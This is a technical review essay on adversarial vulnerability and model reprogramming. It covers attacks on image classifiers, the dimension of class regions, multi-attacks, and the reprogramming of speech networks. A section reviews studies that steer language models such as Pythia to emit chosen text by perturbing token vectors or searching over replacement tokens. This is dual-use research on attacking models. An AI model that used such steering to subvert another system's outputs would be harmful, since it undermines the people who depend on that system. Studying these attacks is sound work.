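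An earlier experiment kept both the model and the photographs the same. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used a vision transformer to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from those of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes. The model takes 384 by 384 images, so Fort enlarged the 32 by 32 photographs. The attack was meant to make the model mistake CIFAR-10 photographs for CIFAR-100 ones. One version could change the 3,072 values of the small photograph before enlargement, and the other could change the 442,368 values of the enlarged one. Both could change each value by at most 1/255.

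Fort measured how often the detector ranks a random pair of photographs, one from each dataset, in the right order. Without an attack, it did so 98.0 per cent of the time. Attacking the small photograph lowered this to 93.1 per cent, and attacking the enlarged one lowered it to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. With a different scoring method, the drops were 7 and 25 percentage points. The test used only 32 attacked photographs, but the difference is large.

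The second attacker can reproduce any perturbation the first one makes, because enlarging a perturbation by interpolation doesn't increase its largest change. The experiment therefore measures how much finer patterns help an attacker when d, the weights and the photographs are fixed. Unlike in the subspace experiment of Godfrey and colleagues, the weaker attacker can change the whole picture, but only smoothly.

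The attacker's greater control doesn't explain why training leaves networks so sensitive to fine patterns. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) propose a cause that depends on the gap between d and the number of directions in which the data vary. It doesn't require classes to be spread out. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks with ordinary training, a larger gap increases vulnerability to changes that lead away from the data but doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

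This may happen because each gradient descent update to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training images. If no training image has a component in a certain direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can use them. Adversarial training can correct them by adding images with components in those directions. It produced the most robust network for every dataset and size that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested, except ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

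## The dimension of the region a network assigns to a class

Haldar and colleagues linked vulnerability to the gap between d and the number of directions in which the training data vary. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the cause is a different gap: the images a network assigns to a class vary in thousands of directions, while real photographs of that class vary in only a few tens. Each class region would then fill so much of the space of images that every image lies close to every class. If they are right, a small change to any starting image should be enough to steer the network to a chosen label.

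### Two estimates of dimension

Salvatore and colleagues call the region a perceptual manifold. For class c, it contains every possible image x with

p(c | x) > p₀,

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to c, and the threshold p₀ is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The images don't have to look like anything.

In the literal sense, the region a network assigns to a class always has dimension d, because the network's probabilities change continuously and a small enough step in any direction from an image in the region stays in the region. An informative measure has to reflect how far the region extends in each direction.

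The participation ratio (PR) does this with a sample of images from the region. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the sample along its principal components. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the sample varies equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the PR is m. Directions with little variance add little to it, so variances of 100, 1 and 1 give a PR of only 1.04.

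Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate. It uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as r^m. If the samples are evenly spread nearby, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere within r₂, so the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is

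μ^(−m).

The 2NN method estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20, and the estimate is the dimension that best fits the observed ratios. In high dimensions the estimate is too low unless the sample is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their 2NN figures for networks as lower bounds.

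Each sample began as an image of random pixels, which was then changed along the gradient that raises p(c | x) until the probability passed the threshold. The table compares these samples with photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Input values searched | PR, network | PR, photographs | 2NN, network | 2NN, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
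| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a text is the set of images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's vector. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used a string of random letters as the text. Its region had the same dimension as the regions for real scenes such as "bedroom", and samples from all of them looked like noise. The high dimension therefore does not depend on the text's meaning. But it could still be a side effect of the sampling method rather than a property of CLIP, because either could give the same result for every text.

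The CLIP threshold is also very strict. Photographs typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description of what they show, so the region for "a photo of a bedroom" excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with an ellipsoid of dimension m, centred on a random point in the cube of possible images. They calculate the ellipsoid's distance from another random point. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so the difference between two random points has variance 1/6 in every direction.

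The ellipsoid has no extent in d − m directions, which together contribute (d − m)/6 to the squared distance. In the remaining m directions, the point lies about √(m/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers some or all of that distance. Treating it as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes gives

squared distance ≈ (d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)².

They drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimate for an ordinary network's class region. R is then about 19.3. For d = 3,072 and m = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509, only slightly less than the squared distance of 512 between two random points. For m = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

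Their simulation gave about 50 at full dimension. The difference arises because the ellipsoid's axes are unequal, so R overstates how far it reaches in a typical direction. Finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid numerically, without treating it as a ball, gives about 52.

The fall from 509 to 50 depends on the size of the ellipsoid as much as on its dimension. A ball of radius 0.1 also has dimension 3,072, but its squared distance from a random point is about (22.6 − 0.1)², or 508, almost the same as for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance.

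Even the large ellipsoid is too far away to account for ordinary adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 means an l2 distance of about 7.1, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.7. The model also gives no reason for larger inputs to be easier to attack. If m grows in proportion to d and the semi-axes grow as √d, the squared distance also grows in proportion to d, so the MSE stays the same.

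A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume either. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap and can't each fill most of the cube. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that the volume of adversarial examples must be very small, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would be enough to find one. A region can still pass close to every image, as thin wires strung across a room can pass close to every point in it. The estimated dimensions therefore only weakly support the claim that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do.

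### Eighteen networks

If high-dimensional regions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by accuracy under attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

The average PR fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for the ordinary network, which classified no images correctly under attack, to about 250 for the most robust ones. The lowest 2NN estimates were about 150. Both figures are still well above those for photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend in PR.

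The PR also differed between classes within a network. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples were unrecognisable. In another with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples looked like those animals. The samples are good evidence that the more robust network responds to features people can recognise, whether or not the dimension estimates are sound.

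Salvatore and colleagues also recorded how far each search moved from the starting noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. They take this to confirm that high dimension brings a region close to every image, but the sampling method could produce the same pattern.

### The starting noise

Every sample begins as random noise, and the search stops when it reaches the region's edge. If a network needs only a small change to the noise to get there, the finished sample is nearly identical to the noise it started from, so its measured dimension is mostly that of noise.

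The figures closely match this explanation. According to a formula from Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, N images of random pixels should have a measured PR of about

1 / (1/N + 1/d).

For a million images of pure noise, the measured dimension would be about 3,063 when d = 3,072 and 130,800 when d = 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples for CIFAR-10 and CLIP. They measured about 3,060 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and their figure for full-size CLIP is within about 4 per cent of the value for pure noise. They also found that samples from ordinary networks have equal power at coarse and fine scales, as white noise does.

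The same effect could explain the trend across the 18 networks. A noise image with 3,072 values has a squared distance of about 256 from uniform grey. A search that moves by a squared distance of 600 can overwrite most of that noise, while one that hardly moves leaves it intact. Robust networks require longer searches by definition, so their samples should have a lower PR even if the dimension of the region has no effect on robustness.

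Starting from photographs would test this. Salvatore and colleagues did so in an appendix, for the CIFAR-10 truck class. Across networks, the distances from photographs correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but they don't report the dimension of the new samples. For an ordinary network, the changes to each photograph are tiny, so the samples would vary almost exactly as the original photographs do, and their PR should be near 10. Plain-coloured starting images vary in only three directions, so they should give an even lower PR for the same region.

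An earlier method that doesn't depend on noise also gave high dimensions. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph of one class and searched for an input the network assigns to another, moving only within a randomly chosen flat subspace. Two flat subspaces of dimensions a and b generally meet in a d-dimensional space if a + b is at least d. So if k random directions are just enough to reach a class, the effective dimension of its region is about d − k.

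For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the search needed so few directions to reach a probability of 50 per cent that every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000. The result didn't depend on where the starting images came from. This is stronger evidence that the regions are extensive, but the method measures a region's size relative to its distance from the starting image, so a small region nearby can count as much as a large one far away. The search also had no limit on how far it could move.

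In contrast, Fort and colleagues found that ordinary networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also produced higher-dimensional regions. These results don't concern adversarial attacks, so they don't contradict the trend across the 18 networks, but they are evidence against treating a high dimension as a defect in itself.

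### What people would accept

The comparison with photographs also tends to produce a large gap, because the photographs in a dataset are a small selection of the images that people would confidently call a cat. The human equivalent of a perceptual manifold would also include drawings and photographs covered in visible speckle. Strictly speaking, its dimension is also d, because a faint change to any pixel leaves the cat recognisable.

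Noise of this kind can mislead the 2NN estimate. Facco and colleagues placed points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose as they added more, because neighbouring points became close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Salvatore and colleagues found no such range for the network regions, where the estimate kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size.

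Even the figure for photographs is disputed. Salvatore and colleagues give a PR of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, while Fort and colleagues give 260. If 260 were correct, the most robust networks would already match natural images in PR. The lower figure is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 principal components account for 90 per cent of a class's variance, so the PR can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

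People may also be easier to steer than the comparison assumes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially robust networks to design small image changes that strongly altered which category people saw. Changes designed with ordinary networks didn't have this effect. Human categories may therefore also be close together in places that ordinary networks don't help to find.

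### Steering a single image

The distance measurements are more relevant to control than the dimension estimates. In an ordinary network, a short search from random noise or a photograph of another class reaches an image that the network confidently assigns to the chosen class. Consistent with this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found targeted attacks only modestly harder than untargeted ones at every resolution they measured. Fort and colleagues found that an attacker who can move far enough needs only a few dozen random directions to reach the chosen class. Restricting each direction to a few pixels raised that number only slightly.

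A working program may not exist even when images are close to every class. Consider a linear model with two classes whose boundary passes through the centre of the cube. Each class fills half the cube and has dimension d. A random image is typically about 0.3 from the boundary in l2 distance, whatever d is, so a very small change can give almost any image either label. Yet no program can make this model do a new task, because a program would shift every image's score by the same amount.

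## One perturbation, many images and many chosen labels

An attacker who can steer any single image to a chosen label may still be unable to steer many images with the same perturbation. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) measured how many images one perturbation can steer. In a multi-attack, the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image on a list, and each image gets the label the attacker picked for it. A universal perturbation is easier to achieve because any wrong labels will do, and most of them can be the same.

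### Finding the pattern

Fort mainly attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 inputs. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and each got a random target label. For n images X_i with targets c_i, Fort minimised

L(P) = −(1/n) × the sum over i of log p(c_i | X_i + P),

where p is the probability the network gives to the target. This is the same calculation as for training a program laid over the image, except that the labels have nothing to do with what the images show. The attack had no limit on the size of P.

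After 200 updates, a single perturbation gave every image its chosen label in lists of up to about 160 images. With longer lists, more images in total got their chosen labels, but some did not. Fort suspects that the optimiser then concentrates on the easier images. Images of random noise were about as easy to relabel this way as photographs.

The list can also consist of variants of one image. Fort found a pattern that made the network classify a picture of an airplane as class 111 when added once, class 222 when added twice, and so on up to class 555. With two patterns added in 288 different combinations, the network's labels formed the outline of a tortoise and the letters "AGI".

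### Resolution and perturbation size

To vary the resolution, Fort resized 1,024 photographs, added a pattern of the same resolution, and rescaled the result to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to the network. The input dimension d therefore stayed at 150,528, and only the number of values the attacker controlled changed.

Higher-resolution patterns steered more images. Fort judged by eye that the number steered grew with the logarithm of image width. Each doubling of the width would then add about the same number of steered images, although it quadruples the number of values in the pattern.

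This probably understates the advantage of a finer pattern, because the finer patterns were also fainter. At the end of training, the patterns' l2 length was about the same at every resolution, but the largest change to any value was smaller at higher resolutions. Enlarging a 32-pixel pattern to 224 pixels also multiplies its l2 length by up to seven, so the fine pattern was much shorter than the coarse one when it reached the network. Fort notes that the largest changes were still well above the usual limit of 8/255. The 160-image result therefore doesn't show what a nearly invisible pattern could do.

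### Estimating the number of regions

Fort uses the length of the list to estimate how many separate regions of confident classification surround an image. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that N such regions lie within reach of each image, and that a perturbation moves different images into unrelated regions.
2. If all C classes are equally common, a random perturbation gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C.
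3. It gives all n images their chosen labels with probability (1/C)^n.
4. To expect at least one success among N possibilities, N must be at least C^n.

For 100 images and 1,000 classes, this gives N = 10³⁰⁰. Fort concludes that a defender can't feasibly add an example from every region to the training data.

The last step mistakenly counts combinations of labels across the whole list as regions around one image. Suppose there are two images and two classes, and the label depends on only one pixel near the first image and only on a different pixel near the second. Changing the two pixels independently gives all four combinations of labels, but each image has only two regions around it. With 100 images and 100 such pixels, each image still has only two regions around it, but the formula gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

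A multi-attack needs the same change to affect the network's scores differently for each image, which doesn't require many regions. In a deep network, unlike a linear model, each image has its own gradients. If the scores changed linearly around each image, an attacker could set all 999 differences between the target's score and the others by solving 999 equations per image. With 150,528 input values as unknowns, the attacker could do this for 150 images at once if the equations were independent. Making the target's score the highest is easier than setting every difference, though the linear approximation may fail before the change is large enough. Having many input values therefore helps the attacker satisfy many constraints at once, even if the boundaries near each image are simple.

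### Ensembles and random labels

Averaging the scores of several networks made multi-attacks harder. Fort trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and attacked groups of them using a list of 128 images. A single pattern could steer fewer images after 500 updates when the group was larger, probably because the networks' gradients partly cancel in the average, which weakens the attacker's influence on each image.

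Training on meaningless labels had the opposite effect. Fort trained one ResNet-50 on the real CIFAR-10 labels and another on labels shuffled once and kept fixed, which a large network can memorise. The second network was easier to attack at a given perturbation size, and a single perturbation could push more images to their chosen labels. To memorise shuffled labels, a network has to separate images that look alike, and an attacker may be able to exploit those extra distinctions. The distinctions may not be useful for a new task, so the ease of a multi-attack is a doubtful guide to how well a network can be reprogrammed.

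### Controlling the output of a language model

An image classifier has few possible answers, but a language model can produce an enormous number of texts. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, first released in 2023, used this to vary the size of the output as well as the attack. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, looks up a vector of numbers for each, and predicts the next token from these vectors. Fort left the weights alone and added a perturbation, again without a size limit, to the vectors of the first *a* tokens. The goal was to make the model continue a random text with *t* randomly chosen tokens.

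For each combination of *a* and *t*, Fort trained the perturbation for 300 updates and recorded the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly when given the correct tokens before them. The maximum length, t_max, is the length at which this share falls to half. Fort proposed that

t_max = κfa/n,

where f is the fraction of values the attacker may change in each vector, n is the number of different texts that the same perturbation must continue correctly, each in its own way, and κ is a constant for each model. The table shows results for Pythia-1.4B, a model with 2,048 values per token.

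| Values changed | Texts (n) | t_max per text | t_max × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 124 | 124 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 262 | 262 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 511 | 511 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 910 | 910 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 71 | 141 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 34 | 136 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 17 | 134 |

The total in the last column grows almost in proportion to the number of values changed, and hardly depends on how many texts it is divided among. Changing a random eighth, quarter or half of one vector's values also gave results close to the same linear trend. In this model, a perturbation to a given number of values has a roughly fixed capacity, which the attacker can use for one long text or several short ones.

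Fort compares models by the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one output bit. Each input value has 16 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V fixes log₂ V bits, or about 15.6 for these models. With h values per token, the ratio is

χ = 16h / (κ log₂ V).

For Pythia-1.4B, κ is 128.4 when all the experiments count, so χ is 32,768 / (128.4 × 15.6), or about 16.

| Model | Values per token (h) | Output tokens per attacked token (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
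|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort describes χ as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25, and takes this as support for a theory that adversarial vulnerability comes from having many more input dimensions than output dimensions. That range fits the Pythia models but not the other three. Three of the models have 2,048 values per token, yet κ varies threefold among them. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but is harder to control. The number of values the attacker changes predicts the outcome well within one model, but vector length predicts differences between models much less well.

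The comparison with images also suggests that no single ratio of input values to output bits applies to all networks. Choosing labels for 160 images fixes about 1,600 bits and took a pattern of 150,528 values, or 94 values per bit. Pythia-1.4B needed about one value per bit. The success criteria differ, since every image had to reach its target but only half of the tokens did, and a longer search might steer more than 160 images. These factors are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly a hundredfold.

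### Why text gives less control

An ordinary user of a language model can choose tokens but can't set their vectors directly. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so choosing one gives 15.6 bits. The token's vector has 512 values of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If control depended only on the number of bits, replacing a token would be about 525 times weaker than changing its vector.

Fort tested this by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeping the best. Controlling one output token required replacing about eight input tokens, while changing a single vector controlled about 24 output tokens, so replacing tokens was about 200 times weaker. A search that chooses one token at a time can miss better combinations, so the true gap may be smaller.

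Text was more efficient per bit, however, with a χ of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for vectors. Fort points out that the model was trained on tokens, not on arbitrary vectors. The comparison also depends on counting all 16 bits of each value, although the model may not respond to the finest differences. If only six bits per value affected the model, χ for vectors would be about 8.1, close to the figure for text.

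The restriction to tokens doesn't protect every language model. Some models that accept images convert them to vectors and insert these among the text vectors, which gives an attacker a continuous input again.

### Results on newer language models

No one appears to have replicated multi-attacks on newer image classifiers, but later work has tested related limits in language models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trained vector in front of a text and measured the longest text that a frozen model could reproduce with 99 per cent of tokens correct. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books, or 792 tokens of random words.

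Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens of random words, slightly more than Fort's 128, despite the much stricter threshold. Random words are somewhat easier to reproduce than random tokens, because a model can often predict the end of a word from its beginning. Fort's short training may also have missed better perturbations.

Kuratov and colleagues confirmed two of the patterns in Fort's results. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of trained vectors, and Pythia-2.8B again did worse than Pythia-1.4B, reproducing 128 tokens of book text compared with 160. Vector length was again a poor guide to capacity across model families. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 values per token, the same as Pythia-1.4B, but reproduced 512 tokens of book text.

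They also found that the limit depends on how much information the text contains for the model, not on its length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits on average for book text and 4,500 for random words. The book text could be twice as long because the model can predict much of it without the vector.

### A known list and a new task

A multi-attack fixes the labels for a known list of images, which is a form of memorising, while a program must also work on images outside its training set. Take two handwritten 3s and two 7s. An attacker might choose "goldfish" for the first 3 and the first 7, and "tench" for the other two. The attack succeeds once the network gives those four labels, and a third 3 has no correct answer. A program must produce "goldfish" for both 3s and "tench" for both 7s, and also "goldfish" for the third 3. A pattern could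 get the first four right by exploiting a thick stroke in one 3 and a slant in the other, then fail on a third 3 that has neither.

Fort didn't test any multi-attack on new images, and with random labels there would be nothing to test. The paper's closest result to generalisation involves a single image. Fort trained a pattern to keep a picture of a bird in one class when added to the picture 1 to 60 times, and the pattern still worked when added about 160 times.

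The digit-reading programs of Elsayed and colleagues also worked on new digits, which is evidence that they did more than memorise. The limited capacity of multi-attacks is further evidence. Fixing labels for the 60,000 training digits one by one, with ten choices each, would take about 200,000 bits, or 125 times as many as the labels for Fort's 160 images. The networks and training differed, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the programs used features the digits share.

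A program may memorise a small training set. The recent tests of programs on EuroSAT used only 160 training images, the same number that Fort steered to arbitrary labels with one perturbation. A program that fits all 160 may have learned nothing about satellite photographs, so only its accuracy on other images shows whether it works. For the same reason, the fact that multi-attacks can control more images at higher resolution doesn't show that larger programs work better on a new task. A larger program may be better, but it can also memorise more images.

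Similar images are harder to send to different labels with one perturbation, which should help a program generalise. Fort made 64 versions of one photograph by adding random noise and tried to give each its own label. With faint noise this failed, because the nearly identical images responded to the perturbation in the same way. They became as easy to separate as 64 different photographs only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original. A program that gives the right answer for one image will therefore usually give it for very close copies too. Two people's handwritten 3s differ far more than such copies do, and whether a program treats them alike depends on what the network has learned.

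Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made frozen language models produce a whole text in one pass from two trained vectors, one placed at the start and the other repeated in every remaining position. A single repeated vector could serve 256 texts of 256 tokens each, each with its own starting vector. Nearly all tokens were correct in the best of ten training runs for each text, and the average accuracy over all runs was 83 per cent. The shared vector resembles a program in that it stays the same while the other input changes. But a program has to work on new inputs as they come, whereas the researchers measured the shared vector's accuracy on the same texts they had used to train it, and each new text would need its own trained starting vector.

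## Speech classifiers used to classify other signals

A sound recording is also a list of numbers, so a speech classifier can be reprogrammed much as an image classifier can. In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) reprogrammed networks that recognise single English words to classify heartbeats, engine noise, the outlines of bones and other time series (sequences of measurements). Labelled speech is plentiful, but the thirty new tasks had only 20 to 3,636 training examples each.

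### From a short series to a one-second clip

Their main network had learned to recognise 35 words from about 105,000 one-second recordings, and it classified 96.9 per cent of test recordings correctly. It has about 200,000 weights, far fewer than an ImageNet classifier.

A heartbeat of 140 values is far shorter than a clip. The user therefore places the series x in a list of zeros as long as the clip, written Pad(x), and gives the network

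x′ = Pad(x) + M ⊙ θ.

This is a one-dimensional version of the 2018 frame, with one trainable number in the program θ for each sample and a mask M that leaves the series unchanged. Yang, Tsai and Chen also repeated each series up to ten times at equal intervals. Ten copies of a 140-value heartbeat take up 1,400 samples of a 16,000-sample clip and leave 14,600 for the program. According to *Voice2Series-Reprogramming*, the notes published with the code, the training script doesn't apply the mask, so the program can cover the copies too, but leaving it out makes little difference to the results.

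The label mapping assigns several words to each new class. With c classes, each gets 35/c words, rounded down and chosen at random. A two-class task thus has two groups of 17 words, with one word left over, and the score of a class is the average probability of its words:

P(class | x) = (1/17) × the sum of P(word | x′) over its 17 words.

The program can make an abnormal heartbeat resemble any mixture of the 17 words. Yang, Tsai and Chen found that this worked better than using one word per class. Because the words are random and no layer is trained, the mapping adds little information about the new task.

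### How large a second of sound is

At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second clip has about as many values as a 73 by 73 colour image.

| Signal | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Shortest series (electricity demand) | 24 |
| Median of the thirty datasets | 193 |
| Longest series (outlines of hands) | 2,709 |
| One second of sound as a spectrogram | about 8,000 |
| One second at 16,000 samples per second | 16,000 |
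| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 |
| Ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second | 160,000 |

The median series fills 1.2 per cent of the clip and would last 12 milliseconds if played as sound. Even the longest fills only 17 per cent. This leaves almost all of the input available to the program, as it was for handwritten digits in a large frame.

A spectrogram lists the loudness of several frequency bands in successive short frames, so its size depends on the number of bands and the frame rate. The speech recogniser in *From English to More Languages* (Yang, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023) uses 80 bands. At a typical 100 frames per second, that makes 8,000 values per second of audio.

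*Voice2Series* trains its program on the waveform, but a fixed first layer converts the waveform to a spectrogram before it reaches the trained layers. The input dimension is therefore 16,000 if the conversion counts as part of the model, and roughly half that otherwise. The conversion also complicates any comparison with the square-root law for gradients, which assumes that randomly initialised weights act directly on the input values.

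### Results on thirty datasets

Yang, Tsai and Chen compared their main network with the best published result for each dataset, by any method. This is a demanding standard for a single method, although they chose the number of copies and one training setting separately for each dataset. As a second baseline, they fine-tuned the same speech network with an added classification layer. The table shows accuracies, in per cent, for the three largest gains, all three sets of electrocardiograms (ECGs), and the largest loss.

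| Dataset | Series length | Training series | Best published | Reprogrammed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm movements, two classes | 900 | 181 | 83.1 | 98.7 | 57.1 |
| Lightning | 637 | 60 | 86.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Finger-bone outlines | 80 | 600 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| ECG 200 | 96 | 100 | 90.9 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| ECG 5000 | 140 | 500 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 58.4 |
| Two-lead ECG | 82 | 23 | 100 | 96.7 | 50.0 |
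| Light spectra of ham | 431 | 109 | 83.6 | 78.1 | 51.4 |
| Average of all 30 | – | – | 88.0 | 89.4 | 57.6 |

The reprogrammed network beat the best published result on 13 datasets, matched it on six and fell short on 11. It matched or beat the best result on all nine sets of sensor readings. Yang, Tsai and Chen originally reported a win or a tie on 22 of 31 datasets in their conference paper, then corrected this to 19 of 30 in January 2022.

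The three largest gains account for nearly all of the rise in average accuracy. The average gain over the other 27 datasets is less than 0.1 percentage points. Yang, Tsai and Chen report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0017) without naming the test, but a paired t-test on the accuracies in their table gives a p-value of about 0.13. The results support little beyond the claim that reprogramming is competitive on these datasets.

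Some of the perfect scores also need checking. Despite its poor average, the fine-tuned network also scored exactly 100 per cent on the lightning data and three other datasets, including FordA, a set of engine recordings. An example log in *Voice2Series-Reprogramming* shows 92.7 per cent on a dataset with 3,601 training series, the size of FordA's official training set, but that run made only 20 passes through the data and the paper allowed up to 100.

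The fine-tuning baseline is too weak to show that reprogramming is the better method. It scored 9.5 per cent on a seven-class dataset of aircraft outlines, below the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing. A carefully tuned network shouldn't do worse than chance, even with the small training sets that Yang, Tsai and Chen blame for the poor results.

Input dimension can't explain why some datasets went better than others, since every clip had 16,000 values. The series were usually longer where reprogramming won, with a median of 500 values compared with 140 where it lost, so they left slightly less room for the program. The choice of network mattered a lot but, as with images, high accuracy on the original task did not make a network easy to reprogram. VGGish, a convolutional network with 62 million weights, recognised 95.4 per cent of the spoken words but averaged only 67.0 per cent on the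 new tasks.

### A bound without input dimension

*Voice2Series* also includes a theorem about the error on the new task:

R_T ≤ ε_S + 2√K × W₁(μ_T, μ_S).

R_T is the expected error on the new task, measured as the Euclidean distance between the network's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. ε_S is the same error on speech. K is the number of speech classes, and the network produces K raw scores for each input. μ_T is the distribution of these scores for series with the program added, and μ_S is their distribution for speech. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

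The new-task error is at most the speech error plus a multiple of the distance between the two output distributions. The input dimension d does not appear in this bound, because both distributions have K dimensions however long the clip is. A larger input could still lower the bound indirectly, if it allowed a program that brings the distributions closer together. But in the first-order model of Zheng and colleagues, d is supposed to act directly, through the size of the gradients.

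The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for these networks. Yang, Tsai and Chen measured a speech loss of 0.17 and, using an approximation to W₁, an average distance of 1.83. With K = 35, these values make the right-hand side about 21.8, but the distance between two lists of probabilities can never exceed √2, or about 1.41.

The theorem as stated also has a gap. Suppose the new task is to recognise two equally common words with their labels swapped, and the model ignores the samples the program can change. The outputs have the same distribution as before, so W₁ is zero. If the model recognises the original words perfectly, ε_S is also zero, so the bound implies no errors, even though every answer is wrong. The gap arises because the proof pairs each series with an independently drawn speech clip but treats the clip's label as the correct answer for the series. Comparing the distributions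 class by class would close the gap, and the bound would still not include d.

Across seven pretrained networks, a smaller average distance always went with a higher average accuracy on the new tasks. Accuracy fell from 89.4 per cent for the network with the smallest distance (1.83) to 60.3 per cent for the one with the largest (5.31). But a user has to train a program before measuring the distance, a limitation that Englert and Lazić also pointed out for gradient alignment.

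### Commands, languages and music

In *Neural Model Reprogramming with Similarity Based Mapping for Low-Resource Spoken Command Recognition*, Yen, Ku and colleagues (2021) reprogrammed an English command recogniser, the same size as the one used for heartbeats, to recognise other spoken commands. The new recordings already filled the model's input, so they added a program of about 16,000 values across the whole recording. They also matched each new command to the two or three English words with the most similar internal representations. They matched the Lithuanian "ne", for example, to "nine", "no" and "learn". Matching by similarity raised accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points over random matching.

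The program alone still did poorly on two of the three datasets. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. The Mandarin speakers have dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate.

| Training data | New network from scratch | Program only | Fine-tuning only | Program and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian, 3 examples per command | 33.8 | 25.1 | 52.8 | 58.9 |
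| Lithuanian, 10 examples per command | 63.7 | 34.4 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
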